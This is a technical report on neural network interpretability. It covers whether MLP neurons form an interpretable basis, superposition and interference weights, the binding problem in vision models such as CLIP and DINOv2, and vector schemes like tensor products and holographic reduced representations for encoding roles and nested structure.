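Neurons did badly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations hⱼ, before the layer multiplies them by the output vectors, and needed about 100 times fewer units. They attribute this to the layer's non-linear function, which acts on each activation separately and so encourages features to line up with neurons. Each entry of the output vector combines all the neurons' activations, so features have no similar reason to line up with it. The experiment shows that a few neurons can carry out a narrow task, but the same neurons might do unrelated things in other text.

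*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, aims to cover whole models. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For most neurons, the strong activations had a single causal role or one that far outweighed the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model that saw only the description could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since a rough idea of the topic is often enough to pass it. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate activations token by token. The simulated activations reversed 73% of the damage from removing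 the neuron, counting only the damage that a simulation could reverse. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Later in November, a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. According to the reply, Goodfire's count left out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, 12% are enough.

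These corrections make explaining large models look more laborious, but they provide little evidence about polysemanticity. A neuron may fire rarely and still have two unrelated meanings, and a model may need 286,000 neurons even if each has only one meaning. The author plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons' output vectors. They interpreted these vectors using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives each vocabulary token the direction that on average raises that token's score.

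To compute it for a given layer, one makes small changes to the residual stream there and records how the final layer's activation vector responds. This response is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the remaining steps: average the matrix over many positions and texts, which gives a matrix J, and multiply by the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores. If uₜ is the row of the unembedding for token t, adding a small vector w at the chosen layer changes that token's score by about

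uₜ · (Jw) = (Jᵀuₜ) · w

The direction for token t is therefore Jᵀuₜ. To interpret a neuron, we put in its output vector and see which tokens gain the most.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the output towards the token "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by these inputs alone, and an automated description based on the inputs that make it fire does not mention the name.

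Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were more spread out, so it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

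The 1% figure uses a narrower sense of polysemanticity than the old examples do, because it does not measure how varied the inputs are. It also depends on the lens, which averages over contexts and expresses every meaning in single tokens, so a concept without a one-token name may not show up clearly. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives that distort the average, and introduced the J++ lens, a version that filters most of them out.

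Neurons can have clear outputs even if the residual stream is in superposition, and clear outputs would, if anything, strengthen the case for superposition there. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if every hundred neurons shared one output direction, there would be about 4,600 directions, too many for all of them to be perpendicular. The argument is not conclusive, because some output vectors may be mixtures of more basic features, like the halfway direction for French questions.

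### Computation in superposition

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons, even when the network is close to full capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The need for compression is also much greater in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the stream has to carry information between all 32 layers, while each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

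Linsefors also cites an experiment she took part in. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They trained the parts to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible necessary on any input. The model's output had to stay the same when they removed any combination of the unnecessary parts, including combinations chosen to change it the most. The method allows more parts than a matrix has rows or columns, so it could in principle have found more mechanisms than neurons. According to Linsefors, fewer MLP parts were in use than there were neurons. This is the most direct evidence on MLP computation in the dispute, but it comes from one model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

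Toy models show that computation in superposition is possible, but not that training generally leads to it. One such model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. In *computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, a network learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. Some of its neurons used the superposition mechanism that the researchers had designed by hand, and others used a strategy that does not need superposition.

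### Interference weights

Superposition in the residual stream should leave traces in a network's weights, as *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains. The effective connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one is a virtual weight, the dot product between the vector that writes the first feature and the vector that reads the second. If there are more features than dimensions, training cannot set all these dot products independently, so some features end up connected for no useful reason. Connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights. When the researchers trained toy networks twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were consistently positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

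*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports a test on a trained transformer. The model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the token "IN" comes just before the final "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other contributions usually outweigh it, and its effect on the output probabilities is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from "IN".

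The researchers scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing a weight changes the output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so someone reading only the largest weights would miss important connections and see meaningless ones. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats, and the probability fell by about 10%.

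This is good evidence for superposition in the residual stream, at least in a very small model. The "utions" connection runs directly from an input token to an output token, so identifying it doesn't require a learned dictionary or a subjective interpretation of neurons. Larger models also have more vocabulary tokens than dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 31 tokens per dimension, compared with 16 in the tiny model.

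The study does not settle what MLP neurons do, because the researchers assumed that neurons tend to be polysemantic and replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input. But the result does limit how useful Goodfire's findings could be. Even if every neuron had one clear function, the neurons would still pass information through the crowded residual stream, and the weights between them would include interference. Removing that interference might still leave many weights, since the tiny model had more helpful virtual weights than the original network had parameters.

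## What a sum of feature vectors leaves out

More dimensions or sparser features reduce interference, but neither can repair the loss that gives the duck on the capybara and the capybara on the duck the same sum. To see how complete this loss is, suppose a network has a direction for each of "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and every feature that is present has strength 1. A picture of a red square and a blue circle then has the activation vector

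x = (v_red + v_square) + (v_blue + v_circle)

and a picture of a blue square and a red circle has

x′ = (v_blue + v_square) + (v_red + v_circle)

Both sums contain the same four terms, and the order and grouping of terms don't affect a sum, so x = x′. Any function f that a probe or later layer computes from this vector alone gives f(x) = f(x′). If the two pictures are equally common, even the best possible probe or layer can identify the picture correctly only half the time.

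The proof does not depend on the angles between the directions, so it holds even when they are perpendicular. It does assume that the features have equal strengths. A network could give "red" and "square" a strength of 2 and the other features 1 to mark which belong together, but the strengths would then no longer measure how strongly each feature is present. The loss also grows quickly with the number of objects. Five colours and five shapes can be paired in 120 ways, and ten of each in about 3.6 million. In each case, every pairing has the same sum.

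### The binding problem

Binding means representing that particular items belong together. Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961) gave an early example of how a network can fail to do this. In the example, one detector responds to a triangle anywhere in the image, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half, and one to any object in the lower half. A triangle above a square activates all four, and so does a square above a triangle.

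Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, turned this kind of difficulty into a general argument against neural networks as models of the mind. They held that thought requires representations whose meaning depends on both their parts and how those parts fit together. "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" have the same parts and differ only in structure. A plain sum does not represent that structure. Many replies proposed other ways for a network to combine vectors.

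*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines the problem more broadly, as the inability of networks to flexibly combine information spread across many units. This definition includes dividing raw input into objects and reasoning with those objects. A sum of feature vectors loses information needed for a third task, keeping the features of different objects apart. The paper's example is a red apple and a green pear, which activate the same features as a green apple and a red pear.

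The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called this problem the "superposition catastrophe" in 1986. His use of "superposition" differs from the one in this report, since the catastrophe can occur even when features don't outnumber dimensions, as with four features in four dimensions.

### Directions for combinations

One obvious fix is to give each combination its own direction. If "red square" has one direction and "blue square" another, the two pictures have different sums. The number of directions needed depends on how much each one includes. For example, a small world might contain 100 entities and 10 verbs, with every proposition made up of an agent, a verb and a patient, such as "the dog chases the cat".

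| What gets its own direction | Number of directions | Example of what the sum confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Each entity and each verb | 110 | "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" |
| Each entity in each role, and each verb | 210 | "The dog chases the cat, the bird chases the worm" and "the dog chases the worm, the bird chases the cat" |
| Each entity in each role of a particular verb | 2,000 | The same two pairs of chases |
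| Each pair of agent and verb, verb and patient, or agent and patient | 12,000 | Certain sets of four propositions |
| Each whole proposition | 100,000 | Nothing |

Role-specific directions take little extra capacity and are enough to encode a single proposition. "Dog as agent" and "dog as patient" are different features, so "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" produce different sums. But when one vector encodes two chases, the sum contains two agents and two patients without indicating which agent chased which patient. Making the roles specific to a verb keeps the participants in a chase separate from those in a meal, but doesn't solve the problem when both events are chases.

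Adding directions for pairs fixes this example, because "dog with cat" is now a feature, but it fails on larger sets of propositions. Suppose that the dog chases the cat and sees the worm, while the bird chases the worm and sees the cat. Swapping "chases" and "sees" throughout gives four different propositions that contain exactly the same pairs.

Only a code with a separate direction for each whole proposition avoids every confusion of this kind, and storage is not the main obstacle to using one. By Vompa's formula, with the same settings as before, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold 30 active features out of the 100,000 in the whole-proposition code, or 48 out of the 210 in the role-specific code. Each proposition takes one feature in the whole-proposition code and three in the role-specific code, so the layer can hold 30 propositions at once with the whole-proposition code and 16 with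 the role-specific code.

The main disadvantage of this code is that it hides what propositions have in common. If the directions are random, "the dog chases the cat" is no closer to "the dog chases the worm" than to any unrelated proposition. The simplest linear reader for "the dog is the agent" adds up the directions of the 1,000 propositions that have the dog as agent, and its reading is off by about √(1,000/4,096), or 0.5, even when only one proposition is active. The network would also have to learn each direction separately, and would have none for a proposition that never occurred in training. It can avoid these problems by building the 100,000 directions from shared parts.

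### Comparing two colours

Some relations are hard to read even when the network keeps the objects apart. Suppose it has separate codes for the object on the left and the object on the right. Let a be 1 if the left object is red and 0 if it is blue, let b do the same for the right object, and let x = av₁ + bv₂. Any linear reader of x produces a score of the form

s(a, b) = αa + βb + c

To recognise that the two objects have the same colour, the reader needs s(0, 0) and s(1, 1) to be above some threshold, and s(0, 1) and s(1, 0) to be below it. But

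s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = α + β + 2c = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

Two scores above the threshold cannot have the same sum as two scores below it, so a linear reader can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. "Different colours" is the exclusive or (XOR) function, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Linear probes on OthelloGPT did badly with black and white as labels for the same reason.

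In this case the information is still there, and two neurons can extract it, because ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is 1 when the colours differ and 0 when they match. If a layer adds this result to the residual stream along a new direction, later layers can read it linearly. One neuron can also compute the conjunction "a and b" as ReLU(a + b − 1), and subtracting twice that value from a + b gives the XOR.

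### Computing conjunctions in superposition

With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a layer that needed one neuron for each pair could compute only a small share of the possible conjunctions. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that far fewer neurons can be enough when at most a fixed number of features are on at once.

One construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both a and b gives an estimate of "a and b". If a and b are both on, all these neurons fire. If a is on and b is off, a neuron fires only when its subset includes another active feature, which is rare when few features are active.

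For a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, m. If the input features are in superposition, the paper's theorem gives growth of about √m, while its abstract gives a looser bound of m^(2/3). These rates describe very large m. The proof of the simpler case uses a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸. For 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ is about 5 million, so the theorem does not guarantee any reduction in neurons at that size.

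Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise conjunctions linearly readable. Conjunctions can therefore appear without training to produce them, which may explain a surprising observation about language models. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had claimed that a language model that linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their XOR, even if the XOR has no obvious use to the model. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but found that Shah was right.

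A model cannot set aside capacity for every XOR, because N features have about 2^N XORs, counting combinations of any size. Marks therefore considers whether XORs might be by-products of other computations. A commenter on the post suggests that this could happen when some neurons help compute both features. The output for one feature would then depend slightly on whether the other is present, and a probe could pick up that dependence. If this is right, a successful probe for "same colour" does not show that the model compares colours for any purpose.

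However, non-linear layers cannot recover a binding once a sum has lost it. A picture of a red square and a blue circle and a picture of a blue square and a red circle both contain something red and something square, so "red and square" is true of both. The network has to compute the conjunction while it still has a separate vector for each object, for example at an image patch that covers only the square.

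### Tests on vision models

OpenAI's CLIP is a popular model for testing binding because it compresses a whole scene into one vector. OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder on 400 million captioned images so that the vectors of a matching image and caption have a high cosine similarity. To choose a caption for an image, one picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's.

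*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on images of coloured shapes, with five descriptions to choose from for each image. CLIP chose correctly for 92% of images with a single object, but for only 31% of images with two objects. For a red cube and a yellow sphere, for example, the options included "red cube", "red sphere" and "yellow cube". A model that detected only which colours and shapes were present would have to guess among these three and would score about 33%. Only 1.5% of CLIP's errors had both the wrong colour and the wrong shape.

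Additional training raised the score on two-object images to 87% for combinations in the training set, but lowered it to 0.25% for new ones. For spatial relations such as "cylinder in front of cube", the original CLIP scored 27% on one set of arrangements and 0% on another. Guessing would give 20%, so CLIP probably scored 0% because it consistently ranked other wordings above the correct one.

Probes of CLIP's separate encoders show that it does more than add up features, although these results suggest otherwise. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirmed that CLIP does little better than chance at choosing between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped (50 to 56% accuracy on three datasets). They then trained linear probes to read an attribute of a given object, such as the colour of the cube,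 from the image vector alone. On two-object scenes, the probes were right 95 to 99% of the time.

In another test, probes had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The other objects already include the colour red and the sphere shape, so only the combination is new. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects. Multiplying the text vectors by one learned matrix also raised caption accuracy on one dataset from 58% to 95%. The image and text encoders had both stored the bindings, but along directions that did not match.

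Some of the probes' success may not depend on training the encoders to link attributes to objects. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes but not to link them to objects, and probes still reached 66% on image vectors and 85% on text vectors. If the vectors were pure sums, probes would reach only about 50%, because each vector would encode both colours but not which one belonged to the cube. These encoders therefore retained binding information that their training did not require, much as the theorem about random layers suggests.

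In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) attribute CLIP's binding errors to neurons that respond to several features, such as both circles and squares. Their evidence is a weak correlation between how many neurons two features share and how often image vectors lie closest to the average vector for the wrong feature. That frequency measures confusion between features, but in a binding error the model assigns correctly recognised features to the wrong objects.

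#### How CLIP stores the combinations

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to a sum of vectors for whole objects, as in the repair that gives "red square" its own direction. Sums of object vectors explained 84% of the variance in image vectors, compared with 71% for sums of separate attributes. The difference is small but important for binding. Subtracting the attribute vectors from image vectors reduced the accuracy of probes for attributes from 94% to 5%, but reduced that of probes for objects only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to 2% or less.

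Uselis and colleagues tested whether the object vectors follow a general rule by training small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of attributes. For scenes made up of objects new to these networks, the predicted image vectors usually had the right attributes, but probes identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned its object vectors largely one by one, which would explain why its two encoders do not agree on them.

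This limit can be avoided even when a scene is stored in one vector. The researchers trained similar pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with 125,000 possible objects. When the training data covered 30% of the objects, the models did worse than chance at recognising the rest, but at 40% they were almost perfect. Among about 500 such models, those that handled new objects best had vectors that could be closely approximated by multiplying attribute vectors together, entry by entry.

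#### How much a single vector keeps

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits, as what a vector reveals about which objects are present beyond what follows from the list of features. They tested Meta's image model DINOv2 on crowded scenes of 18 objects, drawn from six colours and six shapes. Specifying the objects takes 39.9 bits, of which the colours and shapes account for 7.0. That leaves 32.9 bits of binding. The share that a probe recovered depended on the kind of probe and on which vectors it received:

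| Probe | Vectors | Share of binding information |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One summary vector | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | One summary vector | 37.9% |
| Deep network | One summary vector | 42.4% |
| Attention, then quadratic | All image patches | 94.1% |

The linear result looks very different from the 95% that Koishigarina and colleagues reported, but the tasks differ as much as the models do. With two objects, a probe only has to choose a colour for the cube. With 18 objects, many share a colour or a shape, and the probe has to decide which of the possible combinations occur. A quadratic probe can multiply a reading for colour by a reading for shape. Huang and colleagues found that it lost only 2.4 bits when it had to use one colour reading for all objects of the same colour and one shape reading for all objects of the same shape.

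This suggests that DINOv2 stores combinations in a partly regular way. But every colour-shape combination was in the probe's training data, so the result does not show that the regularity extends to new combinations. When Uselis and colleagues tried to predict DINOv2's vectors for new objects from products of attribute vectors, probes recognised almost none of the objects.

### Lost information and lost organisation

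A vector has lost information when inputs that differ in some respect produce the same vector. For example, a red square and a blue circle give the same sum as a blue square and a red circle. A successful probe shows that the information is still in the vector, but a failed probe doesn't show that it is lost, because a better probe might recover it. The deep network failed to recover 57.6% of the binding information from DINOv2's summary vector. That information may be absent, or it may be stored in a form that the network could not learn to read.

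When organisation is lost, the fault is in the researcher's description of the network. The vectors differ, but the list of directions does not show how the network forms its combinations, just as the entry for "the duck is on top" did not. Accurate lists for CLIP and for the models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch could both include entries such as "red cube" and "blue sphere", although CLIP appears to have memorised its combinations while the best of the other models build theirs by a general rule.

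## Encoding roles, order and nesting in one vector

A general rule for building combinations has a binding step, which turns a role and a filler into a vector for the pair, and a reading step, which recovers a filler from a vector that contains several pairs. Researchers have proposed many such rules since the 1980s. They differ mainly in how long the combined vector has to be and how accurately the reading step recovers fillers.

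### Matrix binding

One option is to give each role its own matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the version for an ordered pair of vectors x and y:

r = Ax + By

The vector for "dog" is x, and the vector for "cat" is y. Multiplying by A marks the agent, and multiplying by B marks the patient. The sum Ax + By therefore represents "the dog chases the cat", and Ay + Bx represents "the cat chases the dog". The two sums differ for almost any choice of A and B.

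Suppose that A and B are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space without changing lengths or angles. Each filler direction v then has a copy for each role, Av and Bv. Each matrix sends v to a random direction, so the copies are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the copies of other fillers. We can read these copies like any other feature, using the dot product r · Av to measure how strongly v is present in the agent.

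The error is ordinary interference. If x and y have 50 active features each, r has 100, so the typical error in 4,096 dimensions is again 0.16. The number of possible directions also doubles, but this has little effect. By Vompa's formula, with 28,000 features and the same settings as before, a layer can hold a total of 32 active features with one role, 31 with two and 28 with ten. The error for a long list therefore depends mainly on how many items it contains, and very little on how many roles the network could have used.

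The combined vector has no more dimensions than x or y. Each matrix contains n² numbers, nearly 17 million for 4,096 dimensions, but these are weights that the network stores once.

Wattenberg and Viégas also write the rule as r = x + A₁y₁ + A₂y₂ + … and compare each matrix to a slot where one layer writes data for a later layer to retrieve. Under this rule, the slots can overlap throughout the residual stream and be in superposition themselves.

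### The tensor product

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed representing both roles and their fillers as vectors. The tensor product f ⊗ r of a filler vector f and a role vector r is a matrix with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r. Each cell contains the product of the corresponding two entries. Adding the matrices for all the filler-role pairs gives the tensor product representation.

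For a small example, let dog = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, "dog chases cat" becomes

dog ⊗ agent + cat ⊗ patient = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

and "cat chases dog" becomes

cat ⊗ agent + dog ⊗ patient = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The matrices differ, although simply adding the four vectors gives (2, 2) for both sentences. (The example leaves out the verb, which would need a role of its own.)

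Multiplying the matrix by the agent vector recovers the agent. The first matrix times (1, 0) is (1, 0), the dog, and the second times (1, 0) is (0, 1), the cat. Smolensky calls this step unbinding. It works because (f ⊗ r)u = (r · u)f for any vector u, so each filler is multiplied by the dot product of its role with u. When the role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, this dot product is 1 for the requested role and 0 for the others.

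Overlapping role vectors cause errors. If patient were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matrix for "dog chases cat" by the agent vector would give dog + 0.6 cat. Multiplying by u = (1, −0.75) instead would return dog exactly, because u has a dot product of 1 with agent and 0 with patient. Such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) obtains them as the rows of an inverse matrix. However, u has length 1.25, so it amplifies any other noise in the matrix by a quarter, and unbinding vectors get longer as the roles become more alike.

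At most N role vectors with N entries can be linearly independent. With more roles than that, exact unbinding of every role is impossible, but the error grows gradually. For random role vectors of length one, Smolensky calculates the number of pairs at which the expected sizes of the unwanted contributions add up to the size of the correct filler. This number grows with √N and is about 13 for N = 100. Smolensky calls this estimate very conservative, since contributions with opposite signs partly cancel. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) also note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that unbinding can remain accurate without linear independence.

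#### Binding fillers to each other

Agent and patient roles alone do not show who chases whom when one vector stores two chases, because swapping the cat and the worm leaves the sum unchanged. Smolensky describes the same confusion for letter strings. With roles for first and second position, storing "ab" and "cd" together gives the same result as storing "ad" and "cb".

A product of three vectors avoids it:

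dog ⊗ chases ⊗ cat + bird ⊗ chases ⊗ worm

This code also gives each whole proposition its own direction, but it builds all 100,000 directions from vectors for 100 entities and 10 verbs, so even a proposition that never occurred in training has a vector. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* uses products of this kind to answer questions. Multiplying the sum by the vectors for "dog" and "chases" leaves the vector for whatever the dog chases.

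Propositions that share parts do not necessarily have similar vectors. When each proposition is encoded as a product of the vectors for its parts, the dot product of two propositions is the product of the dot products of their corresponding parts. "Dog chases cat" and "dog chases worm" therefore overlap only as much as "cat" and "worm" do.

#### Length and nesting

The main drawback of the tensor product is its length. A filler and a role with 64 numbers each produce 4,096 products. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) describes how a tensor product representation can itself fill a role in a larger structure. With role vectors of the same length, the second level takes 262,144 numbers and the third about 16.8 million. Even role vectors with two numbers, which are enough to tell a left branch from a right one, double the length at every level.

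### Why matrix binding belongs to the same family

Matrix binding is a tensor product followed by a linear map. To see this, give x the role (1, 0) and y the role (0, 1). Their tensor product representation is a matrix with x as its first column and y as its second. Stack the columns into one list of 2n numbers, (x; y), and let W = [A B] be the matrix that has A and B side by side. Then

W(x; y) = Ax + By

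Conversely, any tensor product representation followed by a linear map is a form of matrix binding. For a fixed role r, the vector W(f ⊗ r) depends linearly on the filler f, so it equals Aᵣf for some matrix Aᵣ. The role vectors also determine how these matrices relate to each other. For example, a role vector halfway between those for agent and patient has a matrix halfway between A and B.

McCoy and colleagues use this general form, with a constant vector added, when they test trained networks for role and filler structure. The map W can also shorten the representation. One such model in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) has 4,096 products but has to match network activations with only 256 entries. This shortening need not lose information. The network's inputs were sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20, which gives 120 possible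 pairs of token and position. The products for these pairs span at most 120 of the 4,096 dimensions, so they can fit into 256.

### Codes that keep the vector length fixed

#### Circular convolution

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, compresses the tensor product with a fixed rule called circular convolution. For a role c and a filler x with three entries each, the result is

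t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂

t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂

t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

Each of the nine entries of the tensor product appears in exactly one sum, and each sum runs along a diagonal of the matrix that wraps around at the edge. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) describes the operation as projecting the product back to the original number of dimensions. For a fixed role, circular convolution is matrix binding with a matrix whose rows are shifted copies of c, so each role needs n numbers instead of n².

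Plate reads a filler with a similar operation, circular correlation. Its first output is c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂, which multiplies out to

(c₀² + c₁² + c₂²)x₀ + terms such as c₀c₁x₂

If the entries of c are random with mean zero and variance 1/n, the bracket is close to 1 and the remaining terms have random signs. For large n, the output is a noisy version of x. A separate clean-up memory then compares the output with all known fillers and picks the one with the largest dot product.

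With two pairs stored in 512 numbers, Plate's variances imply a dot product of 1 give or take 0.12 for the correct filler, and 0 give or take 0.08 for an unrelated one. Plate also finds an approximate formula for the length needed to store k pairs of vectors, drawn from m possible vectors, with a probability q of making any error:

n ≈ 4.5(k + 0.7) ln(m/30q⁴)

With 1,024 possible vectors to choose from and an error probability of 1%, a vector of 512 numbers can store four pairs and a vector of 1,024 numbers can store nine. Capacity grows roughly in proportion to length. The code is inefficient, since identifying three pairs takes less than 60 bits of information, but Plate argues that this matters little for representing complex structures.

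Part of the noise arises because circular convolution stretches some vectors more than others. Plate shows that role vectors whose matrices are exactly orthogonal return a single stored pair without error, although interference from any other stored pairs remains.

#### Binary vectors

The computer scientist Pentti Kanerva developed codes for vectors of zeros and ones. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple version that binds x and y as

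r = x ⊕ P(y)

where ⊕ is XOR applied to each pair of entries and P rearranges the entries in a fixed order. Let x = 1010 and y = 1100, and let P move every entry one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Then P(y) = 0110 and r = 1100. Applying XOR with P(y) again gives 1010, which is x, because XOR with the same vector twice changes nothing. The rearrangement preserves order: binding y with x gives 1001 instead of 1100.

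The filler of a single pair can be recovered without error. Taking a majority vote among bound vectors at each entry combines several pairs into one vector, but makes recovery less accurate. With three pairs, a recovered filler matches the original in 75% of its entries on average, compared with 50% for an unrelated vector. With 31 pairs, the match falls to about 57%. In vectors of 4,096 entries, matches between unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so the correct filler's match is still about nine standard deviations above the 50% average. In short vectors, the random variation is larger, and one of many wrong fillers could easily match better than the correct one.

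This code resembles the others when 0 is written as 1 and 1 as −1. XOR then becomes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the products are the diagonal of the tensor product. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* uses this multiplication to retrieve the value of a variable, since multiplying by the variable's vector a second time cancels it. In experiments by Uselis and colleagues, entry-by-entry products also approximated the vectors of the vision models that handled new objects best.

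### Nested roles and trees

A fixed length makes it easy for a complete proposition to fill a role. This provides another way to keep the two chases apart. With matrices E₁ and E₂ for the first and second event, the vector is

r = E₁(A dog + B cat) + E₂(A bird + B worm)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the dog the matrix E₁A and the bird E₂A, so the two agents of the same verb have different roles. Swapping the cat and the worm now changes the vector. But finding out whom the dog chases takes two steps, first finding the event in which the dog is the agent and then reading that event's patient. The event labels are also arbitrary, so listing the two chases in the opposite order gives a different vector for the same facts. A network would need some way to assign the labels.

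Nesting also arises within a single sentence. In "the dog sees that the cat sees the bird", the patient of the first "sees" is a whole proposition:

r = A dog + B(A cat + B bird)

The two animals that see something have the matrices A and BA.

Plate simulated a similar case, "hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", with vectors of 512 numbers. The vector for "Mark ate the fish" filled the object role of "cause". Reading Mark directly from the full sentence gave a dot product of 0.27, barely above the 0.23 for another person, Paul. Reading the inner proposition first and replacing it with the exact copy in the clean-up memory was more reliable. Mark then scored 0.62, and the next person 0.47. Other people scored close to Mark because all the people's vectors shared features such as "person". This method works only if the clean-up memory already contains the inner proposition, which is a serious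 restriction for a system that has to understand new sentences.

Circular convolution also causes a problem with nesting because it ignores the order of the vectors it combines. The agent of the patient and the patient of the agent get the same role vector. *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (2017) considers this a severe limitation. Plate avoids most cases by giving each verb its own agent and object roles, but roles can still be confused when a verb is nested inside another instance of itself. Rearranging the entries of the two vectors differently before convolving them solves the problem. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) uses another binding operation that depends on order, and reports that capacity still grows about linearly with total length, with no loss compared to a version that ignores order. Random matrices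 avoid the problem because AB and BA are almost always different.

Trees need only two matrices. If a parent node has children with the vectors c₁ and c₂, Wattenberg and Viégas encode it as

p = M₁c₁ + M₂c₂

and apply the same rule again at the next level up. The phrase "small animal hospital" can mean a hospital for small animals or a small hospital for animals. The first reading groups "small" with "animal":

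M₁(M₁small + M₂animal) + M₂hospital

The second groups "animal" with "hospital":

M₁small + M₂(M₁animal + M₂hospital)

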